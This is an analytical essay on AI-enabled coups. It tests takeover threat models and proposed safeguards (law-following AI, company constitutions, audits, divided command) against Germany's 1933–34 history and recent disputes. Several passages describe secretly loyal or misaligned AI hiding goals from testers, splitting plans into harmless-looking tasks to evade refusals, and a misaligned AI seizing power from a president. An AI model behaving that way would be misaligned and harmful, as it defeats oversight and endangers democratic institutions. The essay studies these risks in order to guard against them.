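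Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson names several obstacles to a company plotting a takeover with such a model. Someone with a stored copy of the model might discover its hidden loyalty years later with a new test. An army would also use hundreds of AI systems in different equipment, and the plotters would have to control enough of them without military reviewers noticing.

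Exclusive access means that a few people control far more capable systems than anyone else has. Rising training costs shut out smaller organisations, and the first company to automate its own research could pull well ahead of its rivals. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Davidson said that if a project could run hundreds of millions of copies of an expert-level AI, its leader could divert 1% of the computing power and have the equivalent of a million people secretly planning how to seize power.

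### The "executive coup" scenario

Davidson and colleagues use a short fictional scenario to illustrate how AI could help a head of state remove the last checks on his power:

1. The head of state puts all leading AI development under a new government agency, citing national security. He alone can use its huge AI workforce, which is better than any human at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis.
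2. His party wins landslide victories with finely targeted messages.
3. He uses AI to watch the population and to bring selective lawsuits against opponents.
4. His AI systems carry out a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure. He blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.
5. Once he has enough influence over public opinion and few checks remain, he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own.

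The scenario gives no probabilities and assumes that every step succeeds. Its order of events is closer to El Salvador's than to Germany's, because the leader wins large majorities before declaring an emergency. Hungary is a reason to doubt the second step. In 2025 Davidson cited it as a country that people no longer really considered a democracy, but Orbán still lost the 2026 election. Better persuasion tools might have saved him, but nobody has shown that they would have.

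Davidson thinks singular loyalty could be enough by itself, especially in the armed forces. He is less sure about exclusive access alone. A leader with the best AI advice would probably use it to get loyal systems installed in the army and the government.

The comparison below applies this argument to the steps of 1933 and 1934. Judgements without a cited source are inferences from the history.

### Winning office

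Hitler needed millions of votes to become a serious candidate for chancellor, and then a few men to persuade Hindenburg to appoint him. AI could probably help more with winning votes than with that persuasion.

The most direct evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The table gives the results in points on that scale, with each human effect measured against a chat on a neutral topic.

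| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more, and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

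By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a fourth experiment, on real donations to charity, AI at first raised much more money than professional fundraisers, but its effect on a new donation about four and a half months later was undetectable.

These participants were paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes. A campaign would first have to get voters to pay attention for that long, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. The experiments therefore fall well short of showing that AI could produce landslides. But even a brief shift in opinion could matter just before a vote that was hard to undo, such as the March 1933 election, in which Hitler's coalition won only a narrow majority.

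AI would have been less useful in winning over Hindenburg. He listened to Papen because he trusted him, but the persuaders in these experiments were all strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not hold over persuaders people already know and trust.

### Declaring an emergency

Officials wrote the Reichstag Fire Decree within a day by copying older texts, so AI could have saved them a few hours at most.

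AI might contribute more to the crisis itself. In the Forethought scenario, the leader's AI systems can create an emergency, so he does not have to wait for one. AI could also make false evidence easier to produce and more convincing, though Hitler's government did not need to publish any.

AI cannot supply the legal authority to declare an emergency. Hitler needed Hindenburg's signature to do this, but a president who both governs and declares emergencies can act alone. The constitution therefore probably matters more than the technology at this step.

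### Getting past parliament

An AI system cannot vote in place of a deputy, but Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI to be good at finding weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, as Frick and Göring did with the attendance rules. If the government alone had access to such AI, the opposition might notice the danger too late.

Davidson told AXRP in August 2025 that he expected this ability to develop later than skill in coding or mathematics. A computer can quickly check whether a program works, but a political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and other events affect the result. Developers therefore have much less feedback for training AI in political planning.

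AI might also change what deputies believe about one another. Ermakoff argued that Centre deputies gave in partly because none of them saw enough others ready to refuse. Davidson takes a similar idea from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so coup leaders try to convince everyone that they have already won. In another Forethought scenario, officers take over an AI adviser that most of the military uses, and the adviser tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support. A parliament whose members all relied on one AI adviser would be vulnerable in the same way.

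This would not work on everyone, since the Social Democrats voted against the Enabling Act when they had no chance of winning.

### Running the state and watching opponents

Almost all officials stayed in their posts in 1933, so replacing them with AI would have helped Hitler much less than it would have helped the putschists of 1920. AI labour therefore matters most to a leader with a weak claim to office, because his officials are the most likely to refuse to cooperate.

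Loyal AI would still have removed some minor obstacles for Hitler. The pensions office in Chemnitz could hardly have protected Kurt Büttner for six years if loyal software had processed his dismissal. The Munich prosecutor's office investigated the murders at Dachau, and a loyal AI system there would not have.

Davidson and colleagues also argue that AI would let many governments exercise legal powers they rarely use now because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch many more people and enforce minor laws selectively against his opponents. He could also put AI systems loyal to him into bodies that are supposed to check him, such as an electoral commission.

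Some of this capacity already exists. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems that authorities and companies have deployed in different countries:

| System | Country | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Number-plate recognition |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Identifying suspects in public |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam |
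| Lavender | Israel | Identifying military targets in Gaza |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Monitoring people in Xinjiang |
| Sfera | Russia | Facial recognition in the Moscow metro |

Moscow introduced Sfera for paying fares. By 2022, according to reports cited by Sania and colleagues, police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. Police also arrested past protesters before major holidays, when no new protest had begun. The Xinjiang system collects medical, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority, but reports indicate that it uses simple rules, not machine learning, to select people for detention.

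Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can support authoritarian practices without being highly capable. A government could therefore use it to find and intimidate opponents long before AI could replace its police. In Moscow and Xinjiang, police still make the arrests. The researchers studied features that enable repression and left those that restrain it to later research, so how well democracies can resist such uses remains an open question. Amsterdam, however, did shut down SlimmeCheck after audits for bias.

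### Using force

Hitler used the police, the SA and the SS against his opponents, but he mainly needed the army not to intervene. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a coup with automated forces could succeed in a similar way if a tenth of the military's AI systems secretly obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. An army of AI systems designed to stay out of politics would not have protected Germany in 1933 either, because it would not have intervened.

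After Hitler took power, the SA made demands on him. A leader who used robots instead would have no such followers to reward or fear.

Davidson says that soldiers in the United States strongly oppose breaking the law, so a president could expect little help from them in a coup. But he is not confident that the Constitution's text would forbid robots that simply obey the president as commander-in-chief, because its framers did not foresee them. He thinks such robots would clearly violate its spirit.

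There is much less evidence on military autonomy than on surveillance. The only military system that Sania and colleagues examine is Lavender, which recommended people in Gaza as targets and had an error rate of about 10%. The Israeli army said its analysts checked the recommendations against international law, but according to investigative reports, some analysts spent only about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. This suggests that human review can formally continue after it has lost most of its effect. But Lavender only identified targets, and people still approved them. It therefore provides little evidence on whether machines could replace soldiers or policemen, as the most alarming version of Forethought's argument requires.

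### Securing public approval

For the August 1934 referendum, Hitler relied on SA men and officials to pressure voters and falsify ballots. AI could help a government flood voters with propaganda and identify people who didn't vote. It could not make the approval genuine, but Hitler was able to use the official figures without knowing how many people had voted from fear.

Davidson and colleagues expect that a leader might eventually need less approval. If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose much of their force. A government that taxed AI companies instead of citizens might also neglect its citizens, as some oil-funded governments do. Davidson suggested to 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution had helped democracy because countries gained from having an educated, free population, and that AI could reverse this. This is the most speculative part of the argument because it would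 require AI to take over most of the economy. It also concerns how long a dictator could stay in power more than how he would gain it.

### Objections

The AI that Forethought describes may be far off. Davidson and colleagues quote company leaders who expected human-level AI within about ten years or less, but they also cite a 2023 survey of experts with median dates from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that in February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system by mid-2030. By July 2026, the date listed on the site was October 2032. A long delay would give governments time to prepare for automated armies, but it would help less against AI surveillance, which is already in use.

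Daniel Filan, interviewing Davidson for AXRP, asked why other people would not use their own AI to stop a coup. Davidson replied that the plotters' exclusive access to the best AI would leave everyone else with much weaker systems, and that even with equally good AI, opponents could not install their own software on the government's robots or give it an agency's legal powers. His argument is convincing for a state that has already automated its army and administration. Before that point, courts, parties and newspapers with good AI could still expose a plot and organise against it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if both sides could use the most persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could favour one side by deciding which positions it will argue for.

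AI might also refuse more reliably than people did. It has no pension to lose or family for stormtroopers to threaten, and it could be trained to reject illegal orders. But Davidson and colleagues list several ways such training could fail. The law may be unclear, particularly when institutions disagree about it. A leader could use AI to write legal arguments that persuade military systems to obey, or divide a plan into tasks that each look harmless. Copies of one model would also tend to behave alike, whereas the Centre's deputies were divided until their trial vote. A leader might therefore face millions of refusals at once if the training worked, but none if it failed. Much would depend on who trained the model and who could change it.

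Finally, a few people might gain lasting control without a coup. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies' advantages in data and computing power could compound while states expand surveillance and automated administration. Citizens could lose most of their influence while parliament continued to meet. Davidson and colleagues partly agree, since they think the most plausible plotters would at first want only moderate power. This widens the danger but weakens the comparison with 1933, because Hitler's opponents could withhold a signature or cast a vote on particular days, while a gradual shift may never include such a clear moment to refuse.

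### Takeover by an AI system itself

In everything described so far, a person seizes power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this risk separately from takeover by a misaligned AI system, which pursues goals its developers did not intend.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares an AI takeover to the September 1973 coup in Chile, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. People carried out that coup, but the paper considers it conceivable that a misaligned AI system could one day organise something similar remotely. The analogy does not show how likely this is.

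Better alignment, meaning making AI do what its controllers want, would reduce the risk of AI seizing power but not the risk of people using AI to seize it, because a plotter wants obedient AI. One risk can also lead to the other. A president might wrongly believe that his military AI obeys him and use it to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues think this could succeed for a time, until the AI systems seized power from him. Papen made a similar mistake when he helped Hitler into office expecting to control him.

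Filan suggested that fear of this outcome might deter a company from plotting. If it could build AI that hid a loyalty from everyone else, it would have reason to suspect that the AI was hiding something from the company too. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could teach the system to pass outsiders' tests without teaching it to pass the company's own, more advanced ones. He also expected secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems could hide goals of their own. A company could devote a large research effort to creating a secret loyalty, whereas a misaligned system would have to work out on its own how to deceive its testers. But he agreed that a company seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to spread its systems through the military, which a coup would require.

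## Safeguards against AI-enabled takeover, tested on the steps of 1933–34

Most proposals for preventing an AI-enabled takeover are meant to ensure that people or AI systems can still refuse a would-be dictator. Some would train AI systems to refuse certain orders, and others would keep enough people in control of the systems. The proposals differ mainly in what an AI system should refuse and who decides.

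### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They focus mainly on future agents that can do anything at a computer as well as a human expert. They want the strictest requirements in high-stakes settings such as government, and for core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current AI systems can read and reason about statutes and court decisions.

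They start with government because the threat of punishment restrains officials but not machines. In their main example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner would have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person and the staff who withheld the medicine were deceived. The safeguard therefore has to work before the harm occurs.

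A law-following system also needs a way to decide what the law requires. If it relied on its own judgement, it might reach radical conclusions and destabilise the legal order. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribed judges, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court. Their paper also leaves open whether a US president, whose interpretations of the law bind the executive branch, could override such a system. If one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following system, that judge would have enormous power, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear these disputes first.

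More than forty scholars discussed the idea at Cambridge in August 2025 but did not reach a consensus. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, few participants disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI less than they deter officials. But some worried that automatic compliance would fully enforce rules that legislators never expected to be fully enforced. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the opposite problem. Some actions are harmless when a person takes them but damaging at an AI system's speed and scale, so existing law may not forbid them.

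### Company rules on illegitimate power

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them. These go beyond obeying the law. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the *California Law Review*, quotes the document's instruction that Claude should refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

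Under its constitution, Claude should judge whether a bid for power is legitimate mainly by process, accountability and openness. Claude should consider whether the person is gaining power by means widely recognised as fair, or by fraud, coercion or evasion of constitutional limits. It should also consider whether courts, elections and a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Claude can support checks and balances even when the law does not require them.

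Anthropic's constitution for Claude absolutely forbids a few things, including helping with the most extreme and flagrant power grabs. In less clear cases, Claude has to weigh competing values, such as the rule of law and legitimate authority, political freedom, privacy and protection from harm. This makes it hard to predict what Claude would do if a lawful government moved gradually towards dictatorship.

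Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. The constitution also covers only the company's mainline, general-access models. Some specialised models do not fully fit it, and a military might use such a model.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells its models to comply with applicable laws. Since September 2025 it has also included commitments that OpenAI will not let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. These commitments name particular abuses but do not give the models a general test for whether power is legitimate.

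Critics of Anthropic's constitution have focused on who controls it. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue that constitutional language risks obscuring who has power over AI behaviour and who is accountable for it. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* objects that the document directs the model but gives users no enforceable protection. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi thinks it is much too early to make the text hard to amend, because it will need many corrections. But if the text stays easy to amend, Anthropic can also easily remove the rule against illegitimate power.

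### Audits, divided command and wider oversight

A model's published rules offer no protection if someone has secretly trained it to ignore them, so Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties. They cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors would therefore need to see a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it.

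For military AI, Davidson and colleagues want to prevent any one person from commanding enough machines to stage a coup. Officers could each control a small group of machines within the normal chain of command, or large groups could require approval from several people, and a court could veto unlawful orders. More tentatively, they suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. They also want armed forces to buy from several suppliers whose systems don't all depend on the same AI project.

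AI systems used in civilian government should not serve the interests of a party or a politician. Legislators from all major parties should be able to find out what AI systems can do and how officials use them. Courts should help oversee any centralised national AI project. Davidson and colleagues also propose that AI systems alert independent people if someone asks them for help with a coup.

They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But removing them might provoke resistance, and some leaders would attempt a coup only if they had an easy opportunity.

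### 28 February 1933

In the comparisons below, hypothetical AI systems do the work of German officials, policemen and soldiers under the laws of the time. The conclusions are inferences from the history and the proposed safeguards, not findings by the researchers who proposed them.

A law-following AI system would probably have drafted the Reichstag Fire Decree. The president had the power to issue it, most of its wording had precedents, and a system that predicted court decisions would have had little reason to expect judges to strike it down. The system would also have carried out most of the arrests, because the police could now detain people without suspecting them of an offence. But it would have refused to torture prisoners, since the decree allowed only detention. That refusal would have spared many prisoners torture but left the opposition in prison.

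A system that evaluated process, accountability and openness would have had more reasons to object. The decree had no end date, and it let the cabinet decide when to take over a state government. The government also suspended its opponents' rights a week before an election, and it never published its supposed proof of a Communist uprising. The system might have demanded that evidence, or offered a draft with a time limit and hearings before a judge.

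An AI might also have accepted the Reichstag Fire Decree, because earlier emergency decrees had some of the same defects and the Reichstag really had burned. Anthropic advises Claude to treat its answers as policies for everyone who might plausibly send the same request. Most officials who ask for an emergency decree during a crisis are not planning a dictatorship, so a policy of refusing them all would also block emergency decrees by democratic governments.

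Frick would have decided whether to accept the system's objections if his interior ministry had controlled it. If the developer had controlled it, a private company would have decided whether Germany could declare an emergency. Parliament could not have settled the matter, because Hindenburg had dissolved it.

### 23 March 1933

A strict legal check would have found several defects in the passage of the Enabling Act. A prison system that followed the law would have flagged that keeping deputies from their work required the Reichstag's consent, but Hitler's coalition had enough votes to give it. A system that counted attendance would have rejected Göring's new rule, but enough deputies were present without it.

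The Reichsrat vote offered a better opportunity to stop the Enabling Act. The constitutional court had already barred Reich commissioners from casting a state's votes there, so a system that predicted the court's decisions would have rejected the votes Papen's representatives cast for Prussia, and probably those of Saxony and Bavaria. This alone would not have defeated the act, because the remaining states approved it. But if the system had required independent state governments to cast the rejected votes, those governments could have blocked it.

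The cabinet would have answered that Hindenburg's decree of 6 February gave Papen the Prussian votes. The system would then have had to choose between the president's decree and the court's ruling, a conflict the court had not yet settled. This is very close to the question about presidential authority that O'Keefe and colleagues leave open.

An AI system that judged legitimacy would have had clear grounds to refuse to help pass the Enabling Act. The government had arrested deputies, stormtroopers stood in the chamber, and nobody could enforce the act's limits. In the government's favour, the text was public and the deputies knew roughly how much power they were giving away. A refusal would also have overridden the votes of 444 elected deputies, including the whole Centre Party group present. But Hitler did not need AI to hold a vote, so a refusal would have mattered only if his government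 later needed AI to carry out the laws it made under the act.

### 3 July 1934

The killings of 30 June to 2 July were murder under the law in force when the SS and police committed them. A system that followed the law and a system that judged legitimacy would both have refused to compile the death lists or shoot the prisoners. Obedience to the law would have given more protection here than in the other three cases.

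This assumes the system ignored the chance of a later amnesty. The cabinet had already used a retroactive law to have van der Lubbe executed, so a system trained to predict the final legal outcome might have expected another. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let a system count on a pardon, and the same rule should apply to an expected change in the law.

Once the law of 3 July declared the killings lawful, a law-following system in a prosecutor's office would have closed most of the cases. It could have kept investigating the Silesian shootings that the leadership had not ordered, until Hitler had those cases stopped. The system would then have had to decide whether his order was law, as Göring told the prosecutors. A system that judged legitimacy would have preserved the evidence and refused to draft the law, but it could not have held a trial without prosecutors and judges.

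Hitler also had SS men who were willing to kill, so machines that refused to kill would have protected the victims only if they had replaced those men.

### 1–2 August 1934

Soldiers swore a new oath less than a day after the cabinet passed the law merging the presidency with the chancellorship. Military AI trained to obey its lawful commander would have had to decide within hours whether that was Hitler or Erwin Bumke, the president of the supreme court.

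Bumke had the better legal claim to the office, but the cabinet had a plausible answer, and he never claimed it. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast, that military AI could stay out of a truly ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to the human army. In August 1934, that approach would have helped Hitler, because the army's leaders already supported him.

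A law-following system might still have rejected the new oath, gaining eighteen days, because no law required it until 20 August. A system that judged legitimacy would have had a stronger reason to refuse, since the merger gave Hitler the only office that could dismiss him. It would also have had to give little weight to the referendum, because the vote was not free.

### How the other safeguards would have fared

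| Safeguard | Where it might have helped | What would have weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | None of the four dates | The people who helped Hitler mostly did so openly |
| Several suppliers | August 1934, if one had refused to install the new oath | The cabinet could have banned that supplier by law |
| Divided command | February 1933, while some states still controlled their own police | The Reichstag Fire Decree let the cabinet take over the state police |
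| Approval by several officers | August 1934 | The army's leaders accepted the merger and the oath |
| Ban on partisan use | February 1933, against Göring's orders to assist the SA | The decree made arresting Communists an official task |
| Access for parliament and courts | March 1933, by exposing the defect in the Reichsrat vote | The court had not yet ruled, and many deputies were in prison |

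Audits do badly in this test because the takeover of 1933 did not depend on hidden loyalties. They would be much more useful against an AI company that planned a coup in secret.

Germany also shows that divided command needs its own legal protection. The states' control of their police did divide force, but Papen and Frick ended it within eight months. A modern army could buy AI from five suppliers and still lose the benefit of dividing them if one minister could take command of all five systems.

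Using several suppliers can also make oversight harder. Sania and colleagues found that centralised AI systems under security and military bodies often escape formal oversight, but that fragmented systems do too, because responsibility is spread across many organisations. Several suppliers would therefore offer more protection if a single independent body could inspect all their systems.

### When the law changes hands

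Law-following AI protects people best while a would-be dictator still has to break the law. It would have helped against the torture of 1933 and the murders of June 1934. But after the Enabling Act, the cabinet could legalise almost anything within a day. It could also have ordered a company to retrain an AI system that refused to obey.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate guide than a developer's values because, in a republic, elected legislators make it and independent judges interpret it. This argument is persuasive in ordinary times, but by July 1934 Germany had no freely elected legislators and no court willing to overrule Hitler. Law-following AI would have served the new rulers much as most judges did. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that, apart from its user's wishes, the law should be the only limit on AI.

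A developer could try to solve this by training a system to obey the law as it stood on a fixed date. But the constitution in force in January 1933 allowed parliament to amend it without limit, so the system might still have accepted the Enabling Act. Such a system would also reject later reforms that voters wanted.

Permanent core principles, like those in West Germany's Basic Law, would have ruled out the Enabling Act. A rule like Gustav Radbruch's, under which an intolerably unjust statute does not count as law, might have done so too. But someone would have to decide what these principles mean in a particular case.

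Davidson and colleagues see dangers in every way of settling unclear cases. A system that followed its authors' intentions would give them hidden power. If it always deferred to a committee or a court, the judges could stage a coup. If it relied only on the text, someone could exploit a loophole. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models before deployment on a very large number of difficult cases, including absurd and unrealistic ones. The German cases would be useful tests because the most dangerous orders often had a respectable legal argument behind them.

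### Do refusals give companies too much power?

An AI system that refuses a government's orders may move power from voters to the company that trained it. Voters cannot remove the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI at an election. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI developers are a very small and unrepresentative group. They give the example of Google's image generator, which portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse after Google tried to make it show more diverse people. A company could make an equally bad mistake in judging legitimacy.

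An AI system trained to protect courts might also have made this mistake in Hungary, by refusing to help the new government remove the constitutional judges chosen by Viktor Orbán's party, even if removing them would have made the court more independent.

One reply is that refusing an order is different from giving one. A policeman who refuses to make an unlawful arrest doesn't gain the power to govern, and a government whose AI refuses an order can still ask people to carry it out. This reply is convincing as long as the government has people to ask. If a state had already replaced most of its officials and soldiers with AI, a refusal could paralyse it, and the company would have something close to a veto.

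Law-following AI partly avoids the objection, because elected legislators write most of the rules it enforces. Companies could also publish their rules and let an independent body review disputed refusals. Perfectly obedient AI would not be neutral either, since it would shift power from officials who can now refuse orders to whoever commands the system.

A threatened head of government could also use fear of a coup to seize control of AI companies. He could accuse a company's managers of planting secret loyalties in its AI systems, a charge outsiders would find hard to disprove, and place those systems under his own command. Papen similarly used the bloodshed in Altona as a pretext for taking over Prussia.

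Davidson and colleagues recommend more government oversight of AI companies, so their warnings could help such a leader. But they want the legislature and courts to share that oversight, and they oppose merging AI development into one national project unless necessary to reduce other risks. A government could also inspect a suspect system or suspend its use without taking over the company. This would not help if company managers were already carrying out a coup, when the government might be the only body able to act in time.

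### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", as *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. It also threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry.

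In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to OpenAI for replacement systems, according to an article from the University of Oxford. Anthropic sued, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another statute. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

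OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said that its contract referred to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when it signed, so later changes to those rules would not loosen the limits. Such a contract does not protect against abuses that the rules already allowed at signing.

The dispute tests a claim by Davidson and colleagues that governments cannot unilaterally change the terms on which they buy AI. They were right in the narrow sense that the department could not make Anthropic sign new terms, but it could punish the company and buy from a competitor. Using several suppliers, which is meant to protect against secret loyalties, also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that refuses.

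The dispute was over a contract, so it gives little evidence of whether Claude itself would have refused an order. It also does not show that the department was planning a takeover. A government can have ordinary reasons for wanting fewer limits, which makes it hard to recognise the rare case in which its leader wants them removed for a coup.

### The White House accord and what is binding

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

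Outside auditors could make it harder for a company's managers to build secretly loyal AI, if the auditors can examine the models and training data. But the accord mainly concerns the companies' conduct, not the president's. Trump also said he would choose the person to oversee it, which leaves oversight with the executive branch.

| Safeguard | Whom it binds | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
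| Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec | Each company applies its own document voluntarily | The company that wrote it |
| Limits in a military contract | The company and the department | Both by agreement, or either by not renewing the contract |
| White House accord | Nobody, legally | Any signatory, by ceasing to follow it |
| A statute requiring law-following AI, if a legislature passed one | The developers, agencies or users it named | The legislature, or a court that found the statute unconstitutional |
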